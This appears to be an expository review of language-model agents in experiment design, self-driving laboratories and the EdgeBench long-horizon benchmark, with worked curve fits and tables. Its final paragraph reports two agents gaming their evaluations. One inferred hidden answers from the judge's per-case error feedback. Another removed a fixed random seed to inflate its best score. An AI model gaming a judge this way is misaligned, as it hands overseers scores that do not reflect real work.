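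Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested whether measured results guide an agent's next experiment. The agent chose five batches of 128 genes to switch off, out of more than 18,000, to find those with a strong effect on the cell. In a second version, Gupta and colleagues shuffled the results so that each gene was reported with another gene's outcome. On a dataset about immune signaling, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 59 effective genes with true results and 58 with shuffled ones. Random picks would have found about 23. The model's prior knowledge therefore more than doubled the number of finds, while the feedback added almost nothing.

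On the same dataset, an agent running on the small model Llama 3.1 found 39 genes, while a Gaussian process using Llama's internal representation of each gene found 148. On another dataset, the agent found 44 and the Gaussian process found 23. These agents used models from 2024 and had no tools.

Ferreira and colleagues saw a similar weakness on the autoresearch task. Two versions of LLAMBO, in which a language model reads the full trial history, ran out of memory in 48% and 61% of trials, about as often as random search. TPE, which keeps a statistical record, did so in 11%. Prior knowledge can also hold a search back after a good start. In *Greedy Is a Strong Default* (2026), the first round brought most of the improvement on every task. When tuning a decision-tree program, all the agents then settled on conventional settings, such as trees five to seven levels deep. A numerical optimizer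 found a better, less conventional combination with trees eight levels deep.

Newer agents can write and run their own analysis code, which lets them make better use of results. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, the same language model scored 30% higher on average with a workspace for code than when it only read the history and named the next design. One agent that was arranging the parts of a chip fitted a linear model to the layouts it had tried and used it as a surrogate model to construct the next one. The agents outscored the best numerical optimizer in four of five fields, losing only at database tuning.

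Two features of this benchmark favor agents. Its score gives 70% weight to the average best-so-far result over the run and 30% to the final one, which rewards a fast start. The agents could also read descriptions of the task and its variables. When Chen and colleagues hid this information on six tasks, the mean score fell from 0.595 to 0.465.

Such comparisons may leave out an agent's largest advantage. Bayesian optimization searches only the variables and ranges it is given, while an agent that edits code can add a variable or restate the problem. Gideoni and colleagues got their largest gain by making that kind of change by hand.

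### Combining agents and surrogate models

*Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Sara, an agent that controls a Gaussian-process optimizer. Before each trial, Sara can request predictions and proposals, accept or override them, narrow the search ranges, or switch the acquisition rule. The paper tests Sara on four simulated chemical reactions with six variables each. In typical runs on one of them, the Buchwald–Hartwig reaction, Sara ended 0.3 points of yield below the optimum, while standard Bayesian optimization ended 7.4 points below. LLAMBO, which has no Gaussian process, improved quickly at first but ended 39 points below.

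Brunzema and colleagues modeled these reactions on known chemistry, so textbook knowledge pointed to roughly the right conditions, but it might not for a new reaction. When Sara had no description of the problem, it converged at about the same rate as standard Bayesian optimization. Sara can also change the goal during a run. In one demonstration, a new instruction turned a limit on computing cost into a second objective, and Sara revised the search and kept all earlier trials.

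Ferreira and colleagues built a simpler hybrid, Centaur. A numerical optimizer, CMA-ES, proposes every trial, but on 30% of them a language model sees the optimizer's internal state and may replace the proposal. With Claude Opus 4.6, Centaur beat TPE on the autoresearch task, scoring 0.974 against 0.977, where lower is better. With smaller models, its lead over TPE was well within the variation between runs.

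It is less clear whether an agent needs to be given a surrogate model as a tool. On Brunzema and colleagues' random test functions with 12 and 16 variables, Sara did clearly better with the Gaussian process than without it. They used random functions because the agent had recognized some standard test problems from its training, even when they were disguised. Chen and colleagues instead found that such tools lowered the mean score over eight tasks, from 0.589 without them to 0.538 with the full set. The two studies used different language models, and most of Chen and colleagues' tasks were realistic, with patterns that an agent could find using its own code. A surrogate model probably helps most when the agent has no prior knowledge of the problem and can see no structure in it.

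The agent may also be needed only at the start of the search. When Chen and colleagues had an agent begin the search and TuRBO finish it, the score was 0.570, almost the same as the 0.569 when the agent ran the whole search. TuRBO alone scored 0.475.

Möller and colleagues have used this division of labor in physical laboratories. Their agent writes a program that runs the Bayesian optimization, and steps in again only when something needs interpretation. In a five-day campaign, the yield of a chemical reaction rose from 30% to 59% over 23 experiments. In another, the agent tried to make a liquid whose droplets met a surface at an angle within one degree of 65°. It noticed and corrected a measurement failure partway through, and lowered the angle from 71.4° to 67.8°. It then concluded that the available reagents probably could not reach the target, and recommended changing the formulation.

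## How much faster robotic laboratories learn

To judge whether the agent in Möller and colleagues' reaction campaign learned quickly, we need to compare it with another method's search of the same reaction. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking self-driving labs*, define two ratios for such comparisons. The acceleration factor (AF) is the number of trials a reference method needs to reach a given performance, divided by the number the tested method needs. The enhancement factor (EF) is how much better the tested method's result is than the reference method's after the same number of trials.

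AF(y) = n_ref(y) / n_loop(y)

EF(n) = y_loop(n) / y_ref(n)

Here y(n) is the best score in the first n trials, and n(y) is the first trial at which y(n) reaches y. The reference is usually random sampling.

The table shows two curves for an imaginary reaction. In the random column, half of all designs yield more than 12%, a tenth more than 40% and a hundredth more than 80%. The numbers in the guided column are invented.

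| Trials | Best yield, random sampling (median) | Best yield, guided search | Enhancement factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 27% | 1.0 |
| 6 | 38% | 50% | 1.3 |
| 12 | 50% | 80% | 1.6 |
| 24 | 62% | 90% | 1.5 |
| 69 | 80% | 95% | 1.2 |

The enhancement factor compares the heights of the two curves at the same trial, and the acceleration factor compares how many trials each curve takes to reach the same target height. The acceleration factor depends on the target, so it means little when the target isn't given. The guided search reaches 80% at trial 12 and random sampling reaches it at trial 69, so the acceleration factor at that target is about 6. For a target of 50%, the guided search takes 6 trials and random sampling takes 12, so the factor is only 2.

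The figure of 69 holds for any design space because it depends only on how the designs rank. The chance that n random designs all miss the top 1% is 0.99^n, which first falls below one half at n = 69. An acceleration factor of 6 reduces the number of trials to about 12. A laboratory that wants a 95% chance of finding a top 1% design needs 299 random trials, and an acceleration factor measured on typical runs may not apply to that target.

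### What the benchmarks report

Adesiji and colleagues first searched the Scopus database for papers on Bayesian optimization and benchmarks, and found 4,245. Most of those from outside materials science used mathematical functions or look-up tables designed to be difficult. A second search, for "self-driving lab", the usual name for a robotic laboratory that selects its own experiments, found 111 studies, of which about 40% compared their method with anything else. The final set contains 42 studies and 63 benchmarks, with acceleration factors from 1.3 to 100 and a median of 6.

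Adesiji and colleagues conclude that these laboratories reach top results six times faster than random sampling. Their table lists 33 acceleration factors, but some are measured against grids, other algorithms or people. The 19 measured against random sampling have a median of 5, which supports a slightly lower figure.

They also report that the factor tends to rise with the number of variables. Grouping the 33 values shows that the rise comes almost entirely from the low factors in the smallest spaces:

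| Variables | Number of factors | Median acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 7 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 13 | 10 |
| 5 to 10 | 13 | 7.4 |

The acceleration factor can rise with the number of variables even though Bull's guarantees weaken steeply, because the factor is a ratio and random sampling gets worse too. Suppose the good designs occupy a tenth of the range of each variable. With two variables they make up 1% of the space, so random sampling needs 69 trials for an even chance of finding one. It needs 693 with three variables and about 6,900 with four. If a guided search needs 12, 36 and 108 trials in the same three cases, its acceleration factor rises from 6 to 19 to 64, but its campaigns become nine times as long. Adesiji and colleagues call the pattern a "blessing of dimensionality", although a laboratory with more variables to tune still waits longer for its result.

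Enhancement factors follow a more regular pattern. They rise at first, peak at 10 to 20 experiments per variable, and then decline as random sampling catches up. For a design with four variables, the advantage over random sampling is therefore largest after 40 to 80 experiments. The height of the peak varies widely, partly because researchers use the term for two different quantities. Studies that compare the best property value report peaks between 1 and 2. Studies that count how many top designs each search has found report much higher peaks, up to 23.

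### Why the two factors behave differently

Adesiji and colleagues simulated Bayesian optimization on surfaces with two variables and a single peak in the middle. Their first five surfaces differed only in contrast, which is the highest value divided by the median value. The enhancement factor reached its maximum after about the same number of trials on all five, but the maximum was higher on surfaces with higher contrast. The acceleration factor did not depend on contrast.

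The enhancement factor cannot exceed the contrast of the space, which is the ratio of its highest value to its median. No search can find more than the highest value, and the median result of a single random trial is the median of the space. If nearly every design is decent, the enhancement factor is unlikely to be high, however good the search is.

The next five surfaces had the same contrast but peaks of different sharpness, measured by the steepest slope. The number of trials the enhancement factor took to reach its maximum rose linearly with the slope, because a narrow peak is harder to find. The maximum also rose, so guidance helped most on the difficult surfaces. Measurement noise delayed the maximum, and the delay was longest on the sharpest surface.

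The sketch above shows why Adesiji and colleagues prefer the acceleration factor for broad comparisons. If every score were 100 points higher, the enhancement factor at trial 12 would fall from 1.6 to 180/150 = 1.2. The acceleration factor would stay the same, because the guided search would still reach the equivalent target at trial 12 and random sampling at trial 69. Its weakness is that it keeps rising until the search finds the optimum, so a longer campaign with a more ambitious target can produce a larger factor using the same method.

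### Inside the individual studies

*Benchmarking the Acceleration of Materials Discovery by Sequential Learning* (Rohr and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known replayed benchmark. It used four sets of 2,121 metal-oxide catalysts, each set made from mixtures of six metals. Automated equipment had already made every catalyst and measured its overpotential, the extra voltage it needs to produce oxygen from water. A simulated search could look up each result instead of running the experiment, so Rohr and colleagues could cheaply repeat the search many times.

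Model-guided search was tested on three goals: finding any good catalyst, finding all the good ones, and training a model that predicts how the untested ones perform. In the best case, it was 20 times faster than random choice. It was substantially slower than random choice when the model didn't suit the goal, so a laboratory that has to pick its model before seeing any data can't count on a 20-fold speedup.

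Gongora and colleagues had a robot print and crush small plastic structures called crossed barrels, which have four design variables. The reference was a grid of 600 designs, each tested three times. Bayesian optimization found tougher structures with 18 times fewer experiments, or about 100 compared with the grid's 1,800. If the optimizer tested each design only once, it tried about 6 times fewer designs than the grid. Adesiji and colleagues also list a factor of 56 for the same campaign with a different performance target. The enhancement factor was only 1.2, because random search soon finds a barrel almost as tough as the toughest one.

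How set-up experiments are counted can matter even more. Bateni and colleagues tuned quantum dots, tiny light-emitting crystals, over nine variables. They first ran 150 experiments spread evenly over the space, and the best reached a light yield of 151%. (A yield above 100% means that the dots emit more photons than they absorb.) Bayesian optimization, trained on those results, then reached 158% in four more experiments. The review's acceleration factor of 37.5 is 150 divided by 4. With the training data included, the campaign took 154 experiments to reach a yield only slightly above the best of the first 150. This doesn't support a factor of 37.5, but it isn't evidence of failure either, since nobody knows how many evenly spread experiments it would have taken to reach 158%.

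Adesiji and colleagues also point out that most campaigns don't count the experiments that people ran beforehand to choose the ranges of the variables and get the equipment working. They suggest running long campaigns, so that this preparation is spread over more trials. A factor of 6 on a 12-trial search saves 57 trials, and a difficult set-up could easily use up that saving.

### How far to trust a factor of six

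Of the 33 acceleration factors, 19 come from replayed data, seven from computer models and only seven from what Adesiji and colleagues class as physical comparisons. Replays take few resources and the best answer is known, but they restrict the search to designs already measured, and each design always returns the same value, including any measurement noise. The largest factor in the review, 100, comes from a simulation built on data from metal-film experiments. In that simulation, 100 guided steps matched 10,000 random ones.

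The median factor is 18 in the physical comparisons and 5 in the replays, so there is no sign that replays exaggerate the method's advantage. But the physical comparisons are too few and too different to rule it out. Three of the seven concern crossed barrels, three use a grid as the reference, and one is the quantum-dot campaign, whose training data were not counted. The factors across the whole collection may also be too high, because laboratories have less reason to publish disappointing comparisons.

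Random sampling is also a weak baseline, because no chemist picks conditions that way. Only two of the 33 factors involve people, and both are 1.3. In one, experts needed 13 or 14 trials to find the best temperature for a synthesis, while Bayesian optimization needed ten once it had suitable settings. In the other, on battery electrolytes, the review's table compares people with random search rather than with a guided loop.

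A larger test used existing yield data for a reaction with ten variables. Shields and colleagues compared 50 expert chemists with 50 runs of Bayesian optimization. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, which suggests their knowledge of chemistry gave them a better start. By the fifteenth experiment, the optimizer's average had passed theirs. It found the best conditions in the data within 50 experiments, and none of the chemists found them. A chemist is therefore the better choice when only five experiments are possible, and the acceleration factor against people depends heavily on the number of experiments.

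### Campaigns led by language models

Most studies in the review used Bayesian optimization. OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, which runs an automated laboratory in Boston, instead used the language model GPT-5 to design the experiments. The goal was to make a fluorescent test protein at the lowest cost per gram using cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell extract, DNA and chemicals instead of in living cells. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe six rounds of experiments in six months in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (titer is the amount of protein per liter).

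| Round | Plates | Recipes | New in this round | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | No earlier data; staff adjusted stock solutions to reduce variation | Starting level |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Results of round 0 | Lower cost, similar titer |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Extra reagents that GPT-5 had asked for | Lower cost, higher titer |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Better cell extract, new DNA, internet, analysis software, a rival group's paper, more data | Large improvement in both |
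| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Little change in method | Lower cost, higher titer |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | A scoring guide for selecting GPT-5's designs | Similar cost per liter, much higher titer |

The best recipe cost $422 per gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and the titer rose by 27%. OpenAI emphasizes that GPT-5 set the new record within three rounds of receiving a computer, a browser and relevant papers. But those tools were introduced at the same time as better cell extract, new DNA and the paper describing the previous record, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement in round 3 came from the tools. Round 5 also had twice as many plates as round 4, which by itself tends to improve the best result.

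Part of the saving came from settings that the laboratory had fixed. All six of the best recipes used the standard reaction's 25% cell extract and 5 nanomolar DNA, compared with 30% and 8.7 nanomolar in the previous record. Extract and DNA accounted for more than 90% of that record's cost. Based on the published figures, the cost per liter fell by about $390, of which only about $65 came from the other reagents, which GPT-5 chose. The lower cost per liter alone would have brought the cost per gram to about $535, and the higher titer brought it to $422. GPT-5 still deserves some credit for the saving on extract and DNA, because a recipe with less of both might well have produced less protein.

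Smith and colleagues had no reference campaign. They took the $698 figure from another group's published results, and they didn't give random sampling, Bayesian optimization or a team of chemists the same robots and budget. The campaign therefore has no acceleration factor, even though it tested more recipes than the physical comparisons in the review.

In *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*, Yeow, Xiao and colleagues at the University of Liverpool ran such a comparison, using a mobile robot to mix and test catalysts that produce hydrogen under light. Each recipe could contain up to ten of 25 ingredients. GPT-5.1 directed the first 23 batches of 16 experiments. From that point, a team of chemists directed ten more batches and the model, in separate runs, also directed ten, all on the same robot. The researchers then remeasured the best recipes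 15 times each.

| Who directed the last 160 experiments | Hydrogen, µmol per hour (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Chemists | 126 ± 8 |
| GPT-5.1, one run | 117 ± 17 |
| GPT-5.1, another run | 103 ± 15 |

Relative to the chemists, the model's enhancement factors are 0.93 and 0.82. The gap looks small in these ratios because both started from a good recipe, which produced about 93 µmol per hour in a separate test. The chemists improved on that by 33 µmol per hour, and the model by 24 and 10.

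The chemists won by replacing an ingredient that the model's proposals had converged on. One of their first ideas was to try three other light-absorbing polymers in the best recipe, and their winning recipe combined one of these with more platinum. When Yeow and colleagues restarted the model 20 times from the same point, 194 of its 320 proposals used the old polymer with the same three other ingredients, and only two used the chemists' winning combination.

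The comparison involved one team of chemists, who spent about 35 hours thinking, while the model took roughly one hour. The batch size may also have put the model at a disadvantage. Cissé, Cooper and colleagues (2026), from the same university, found in *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?* that language models working alone did best when they chose one experiment at a time.

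Möller and colleagues also compared their agent's 59% yield with the result of a campaign that people had directed on the same reaction and robot, also using Bayesian optimization. The human-directed campaign reached 63.9% when it had spent as much on consumables as the agent, and 70.9% in 50 experiments. At equal spending, the agent's enhancement factor was therefore 0.92. However, at the operator's request, the agent balanced yield against reagent use in 14 of its 17 guided experiments and optimized yield alone only in the last three. Its campaign used 39% as much starting material as the human-directed one and cost 13% less overall, including $110 for the language model.

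An agent can still look good against random choice on a small problem. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Aspuru-Guzik, 2026) describes an agent that chose which of 28 samples to inject into a chemical analyzer, in a replay of stored data. It measured the best reaction condition at about the seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 in random order, for an acceleration factor of about 2. The highest possible factor was 14.5, for measuring the best condition on the first injection.

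A faster search is useful only if the measured gains are real. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a Google prototype whose agent designs molecules, has a robot test them and revises its designs. In one screen the agent seemed to have found better molecules, but added controls showed that they did not really recognize their target. The agent then changed its design rule, and the next round improved. In Liverpool, GPT-5.1 received only the gas detector's final numbers, which did not show that the best catalysts were saturating the detector. People spotted the distorted signal after 20 batches and cut the light exposure from 60 minutes to 15.

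## How language-model agents improve over hours of work

Few laboratories can afford to repeat a robotic campaign, so its learning curve usually comes from one or two runs. Software tasks are much cheaper to repeat. *EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) presents about 2,000 learning curves, each from an agent that worked on one task for 12 hours. The paper reports that each model's average score follows a log-sigmoid curve almost exactly, and calls this a scaling law.

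### Tasks, judge and scoring

EdgeBench has 134 tasks in six families. The last column gives the average 12-hour score of the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Family | Tasks | Example | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and machine learning | 39 | Reconstruct a gravitational-wave signal | 48.5 |
| Systems and software engineering | 36 | Design a processor | 67.4 |
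| Combinatorial optimization | 19 | Plan routes for delivery vehicles | 36.5 |
| Professional knowledge work | 19 | Audit insurance claims for fraud | 47.0 |
| Formal mathematics | 13 | Write a machine-checked proof of a case of Fermat's last theorem | 55.0 |
| Games and simulators | 8 | Play the dungeon game NetHack | 39.3 |

ByteDance Seed built more than 90% of the tasks from scratch. On tasks with a record of human effort, experts spent 57 hours on average and 320 at most.

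The agent works in an isolated environment that contains the task's files and some local tests. During the run, it can submit its work to a private judge in a separate environment. The judge runs hidden tests and returns feedback, such as a score, a list of failed tests or a critique. The evaluation software also sends the judge a snapshot of the work at regular intervals, without showing the agent the result. If the agent tries to stop early, the software prompts it to continue, and it restarts the agent after a crash. All the curves plot the best score so far.

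The other four models were GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, all from the first half of 2026. Three 12-hour runs per task with each of the five models come to about 24,000 hours. The total was about 38,000 hours, and longer runs probably account for much of the difference.

### Fitting the curve by hand

The log-sigmoid formula gives the average score S after t hours as

S(t) = S_max / [1 + (t_mid/t)^β]

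S_max is the ceiling that the curve approaches. t_mid is the time at which the score reaches half of that ceiling. The exponent β sets the steepness. The formula is easier to interpret when rearranged as

S / (S_max − S) = (t/t_mid)^β

The left side is the ratio of points gained to points still missing. Doubling the time multiplies this ratio by 2^β, so the ratio also doubles if β = 1.

Three scores are enough to find all three parameters if each is measured at twice the time of the previous one. Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 after two hours, 45.7 after four and 49.8 after eight.

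1. Take the reciprocals of the scores, which are 0.02564, 0.02188 and 0.02008. Under the formula, 1/S equals 1/S_max plus a term that shrinks by the factor 2^(−β) with each doubling of time.
2. Divide the second drop, 0.00180, by the first, 0.00376. The result is 0.479, so β is 1.06.
3. Add up all the drops still to come. They form a geometric series with the sum 0.00180 × 0.479 / (1 − 0.479) = 0.00166.
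4. Subtract this sum from the last reciprocal. That leaves 1/S_max = 0.01842, so the ceiling is 54.3.
5. Put the two-hour score back into the formula, which gives a t_mid of 0.83 hours, or 50 minutes.

At 12 hours, the formula then predicts 54.3 / [1 + (0.83/12)^1.06] = 51.3, which is the score that Opus 4.8 actually reached. The same calculation for the other models gives these results:

| Model | Scores at 2, 4 and 8 hours | Ceiling | t_mid (hours) | β | Predicted at 12 hours | Observed |
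|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0, 45.7, 49.8 | 54.3 | 0.83 | 1.06 | 51.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8, 42.1, 46.3 | 55.8 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 48.2 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7, 34.0, 38.0 | 55.3 | 1.5 | 0.46 | 40.1 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0, 30.4, 34.9 | 66.3 | 6.1 | 0.39 | 37.5 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3, 27.1, 29.9 | 34.7 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 31.1 | 31.0 |

ByteDance Seed fits the whole curve, so its parameters will differ somewhat from these. The only large miss is for GPT-5.4, whose service was often interrupted after the sixth hour.

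The slow start of the S-shape is visible only on a logarithmic time axis. On a linear axis, returns diminish almost from the beginning. Opus 4.8 scored 39 points in its first two hours and added only 12 in the next ten.

### How well the fit holds up

The curves explain 99.8% of the variation in the average scores (R² = 0.998), but this is weak evidence for their formula. An average of best-so-far scores rises smoothly whatever the cause, and many formulas can fit a smooth rise. Even a straight line on a logarithmic time axis explains 99.9% of the variation in GLM-5.1's six published scores, from two to 12 hours, and 97% in Opus 4.8's.

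Comparing the fit with other curves is more informative. ByteDance Seed fitted five formulas to the 12-hour averages and to the averages of some longer runs. The typical error (root mean square) is in points on the 100-point scale.

| Curve | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid | 0.390 |
| Log-probit | 0.398 |
| Log-Gompertz | 0.402 |
| Weibull | 0.404 |
| Straight line in log time | 0.717 |

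The straight line fits clearly worse, partly because it has only two parameters and the others have three. The four S-curves differ by 0.014 points. ByteDance Seed acknowledges that the data are not enough to distinguish them, but prefers the log-sigmoid because of a theory about how agents make progress.

The longer runs lasted 28 hours on 80 tasks with four models, and 72 hours on 18 tasks with two models. The log-sigmoid still explained at least 99.3% of the variation in every case. Several days of data provide a better test of whether improvement levels off than 12 hours do, but the 72-hour sample is small.

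In the strongest test, ByteDance Seed fitted each model's curve to only the first 6.5 hours, then compared the curve's predictions with the actual scores up to hour 12. The typical error was below one point for all five models. That accuracy is useful for Opus 4.8, which gained 3.2 points between hours 6 and 12. It is less impressive for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which gained only two points, because a forecast of no further improvement would have had a typical error of little more than one point. These forecasts were also for averages over 134 tasks, and forecasting a single run is much harder.

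Accurate forecasts of the next few hours do not make the ceiling reliable. GLM-5.1 has the highest ceiling in the hand fits, although it came fourth at every published time. If its eight-hour score had been 34.8 instead of 34.9, its ceiling would fall from 66 to 61, while the 12-hour prediction would fall by only 0.2. The choice of formula matters even more. Three of the S-curves, drawn exactly through GLM-5.1's scores at two, four and eight hours, give the following results:

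| Curve | Prediction at 12 hours | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 37.5 | 51 |
| Log-sigmoid | 37.5 | 66 |
| Log-Gompertz | 37.5 | 99 |

The observed 12-hour score was 37.4, so all three curves pass the test, but their estimates of how much of the benchmark GLM-5.1 would eventually solve range from half to nearly all. The ceiling can be estimated more precisely when a model's curve has almost leveled off, as with Opus 4.8, for which the same three formulas give ceilings between 52 and 55. ByteDance Seed describes the ceiling as what is attainable over the fitted period, because longer runs may make new approaches possible.

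### The theory behind the formula

ByteDance Seed derives the log-sigmoid from a model in which the solved parts of a task help the agent solve the rest. In a software task, for example, an agent can debug a program only after it has a version that runs.

1. The score of a task consists of many small units, such as tests to pass. Each unit is either locked or unlocked, and an unlocked unit stays unlocked.
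2. Unlocked units help to unlock others, by amounts that differ from pair to pair. The more help a locked unit receives, the more likely it is to open next.
3. The help is so evenly spread that only the overall shares matter. If x is the unlocked share of the attainable score, progress is proportional to x(1 − x).
4. Each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching required, while the agent searches at a steady pace. The difficulty it can handle therefore grows with the logarithm of time.
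5. Averaging over many tasks removes the jumps in individual curves.

The third step makes progress slow at the start, when the agent has little to build on, and near the end, when little of the score is left to unlock. The product x(1 − x) is 0.09 when a tenth of the score is unlocked, 0.25 at one half, and 0.09 again at nine tenths.

For the fourth step, suppose the first level of difficulty takes one hour to search and each further level takes twice as long as the one before. The agent finishes successive levels after 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 hours, so each new level roughly doubles the total time. Combining the two steps gives

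dx/d(log t) = βx(1 − x)

and the solution of this equation is the log-sigmoid formula.

The mathematics is sound, but the result depends mostly on its assumptions. ByteDance Seed needs only the second step to prove that expected progress equals the total help from unlocked to locked units, weighted by their scores. It assumes the even spread of help in the third step, and the exponential growth of search and the steady pace in the fourth. Nobody has mapped the units of a real task and measured how much they help each other. A bottleneck, like the highly connected component in McNerney and colleagues' designs, would violate the third step's assumption, because progress would then depend on which units the agent had unlocked as well as how many.

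The averaging in the fifth step also assumes that all tasks have nearly the same midpoint and steepness. The per-task scores that ByteDance Seed published for 51 of the tasks make the assumption about midpoints doubtful. On a graph-coloring problem, Opus 4.8 scored 70.8 points after two hours and 73.4 after 12. On a scientific task that involves tracing a source, it scored 7.5 points after two hours, 19.8 after four and 48.4 after 12. It reached half of its final score well before the second hour on the first task, but only after the fourth hour on the second. If midpoints vary this much, the average can still look like an S-curve, but its midpoint and steepness mainly describe the mix of tasks. ByteDance Seed lists this among the ways its theory could fail.

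### Learning compared with luck

The same formula can also arise without any learning. Suppose an agent makes independent attempts at each part of a task and solves it at a constant rate λ. The chance that the part is solved by time t is then 1 − e^(−λt). If some parts are easier than others, so that the rates follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/t_mid, the average share solved is

1 − 1/(1 + t/t_mid) = 1/(1 + t_mid/t)

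This is a log-sigmoid curve with β = 1. If it is drawn through Opus 4.8's scores at two and eight hours, it gives 45.6 at four hours and 51.4 at 12. The observed scores were 45.7 and 51.3. A search with no memory would therefore match the average curve of the best model. ByteDance Seed associates independent attempts with an exponential curve instead, but that holds only for a single task with a single success rate.

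To test whether accumulated experience helps the agent, ByteDance Seed ran Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks under two conditions. In one, the agent worked continuously for 12 hours and kept its files, notes and feedback. In the other, it made six two-hour attempts, each from scratch, and only the best result counted. ByteDance Seed estimated the score after six hours of restarts, for example, by averaging the best result from every possible set of three attempts.

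The continuous run stayed ahead of the restarts and finished at 43.0, compared with 36.1. Luck in repeated sampling therefore cannot explain the whole curve. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from replaying recorded runs on two other benchmarks. Cutting off a run that was still working and giving its remaining time to a fresh one lowered the score by 5.8 points on AutoLab and 5.1 on FrontierSWE.

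The 6.9-point gain reflects everything the agent keeps, and some of that is not learning in the ordinary sense. An agent that starts afresh has to read the task and build a working program again, which takes part of its two hours. An agent that runs continuously also starts each edit from its best program so far, so even blind changes could improve the program steadily, as in the (1+1) evolution strategy. To isolate what the agent learned from feedback, an experimenter would have to leave the program in place and delete or shuffle the results, as Gupta and colleagues did with their genes.

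A smaller test suggests that much of the useful experience can be stored in files. On 14 tasks, ByteDance Seed repeatedly restarted the agent in a new session in the same workspace, with a progress file containing the agent's notes and the judge's feedback. GPT-5.5 averaged 43.4 with restarts and 42.6 in one continuing session, while GPT-5.4 averaged 27.6 and 26.1. The results varied widely between tasks, so the small improvements may be due to chance, but losing the conversation did no obvious harm when the program and the notes were kept.

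The amount of text the model can read at once still matters. On 42 tasks, ByteDance Seed compared Opus 4.8 with context windows of one million and 200,000 tokens. With the larger window, it scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after 12. The advantage shrank slightly as the history got longer, whereas it should have grown if the main benefit were better memory of a long run. The benefit therefore seems to come early, perhaps because more of the task's material fits in the window.

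This result also affects the ranking of the models. Opus 4.8 mostly ran with the larger window in the main experiment, while the others had between 200,000 and 256,000 tokens. Its final lead over GPT-5.5 was 2.9 points, less than the gain from the larger window on the 42 tasks.

### One run in detail

ByteDance Seed traced one 12-hour run by GPT-5.5 on the gravitational-wave task. The agent received raw data from LIGO's two detectors, in Hanford and Livingston, and had to recreate the published analysis of the first gravitational wave detected. It had no internet access. The judge scored five components: the waveform at each detector (15% of the score each), the spectrogram at each detector (20% each), and the speed and separation of the two black holes (30%).

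| Hours | Best score by the end | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 47.1 | Built a working analysis, which scored 42.8, then replaced a noisy estimate of frequency |
| 1 to 4 | 52.3 | Centered the analysis on the moment of the merger |
| 4 to 5 | 59.7 | Calibrated the model of the two black holes |
| 5 to 11.5 | 66.9 | Aligned and corrected the Hanford waveform |
| 12 | 67.0 | Made a small correction to the Livingston waveform |

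Of the agent's 224 submissions, 27 raised the best score by at least 0.1 points. In 224 independent random draws, only about six would set a new best score on average, although the comparison is loose because each submission built on earlier ones.

The component scores seem to have guided the search. General changes to the signal processing had stopped helping when the judge's feedback showed that the black holes' motion was the largest remaining gap. The agent then concentrated on the source's mass, and within 17 submissions the motion score rose from 64.2 to 89.0. That component carries 30% of the weight, so its gain accounts for the entire 7.4-point rise in the total. Later, the Hanford waveform score rose from about 47 to 95, which accounts for the next 7.2 points. Both improvements would have been harder to find if the judge had returned only the total.

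The final analysis was uneven. The two spectrograms scored 43 and 45, and the Livingston waveform scored 57. ByteDance Seed says that many of the points came from calibration and parameter search, without a coherent analysis from start to finish. This is a single run on an event that the model had almost certainly read about in training, and the run was chosen because it illustrates the process well.

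### What averaging and best-so-far scores hide

Almost no individual task follows the smooth curve. On the task about Fermat's last theorem, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both averaged 50.6 points after six hours. GPT-5.5 then rose to 66.7 by hour 8 and 75.1 by hour 10, while Opus 4.8 stayed at 50.6 until the end. On a task about routing forklifts in a warehouse, GPT-5.4 scored zero at all six published times. ByteDance Seed found that the fitting error fell steadily as it increased the number of tasks averaged from one to all 134, and it presents the law as a property of large collections of tasks.

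The average also depends on which tasks are included. The 51 public tasks include all eight games and 14 of the 19 optimization problems, but only four of the 39 scientific ones. On this subset, the hand fit predicts 12-hour scores about 0.6 points too low for both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. For GLM-5.1, no log-sigmoid passes exactly through the scores at two, four and eight hours, because the model gained more between four and eight hours (4.0 points) than between two and four (2.8).

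Best-so-far scoring also makes the curves smoother, because it removes every setback. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a benchmark that gives credit for partial progress, the mean score rose from 0.29 after 30 minutes to 0.43 at the end, but 65 of 693 runs ended more than 0.05 below an earlier checkpoint. These drops were mostly in games and puzzles, where a later action can spoil what the agent has already achieved. Scoring the best version is reasonable for a program, since someone can save it, but it overstates performance on tasks where mistakes cannot be undone.

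A rising score can also come from exploiting the judge. ByteDance Seed found an example while developing the tasks. An agent was supposed to predict the flow of a fluid, but the judge reported the error on each hidden case, and the agent used more than 400 submissions to work out the hidden answers from these errors. Its table of answers scored a perfect 1.000, while the best attempt based on physics scored 0.165. In NetHack, an agent removed a fixed random seed so that its results would vary more. Over 311 submissions, its best score was 1,501 and its average was 484.

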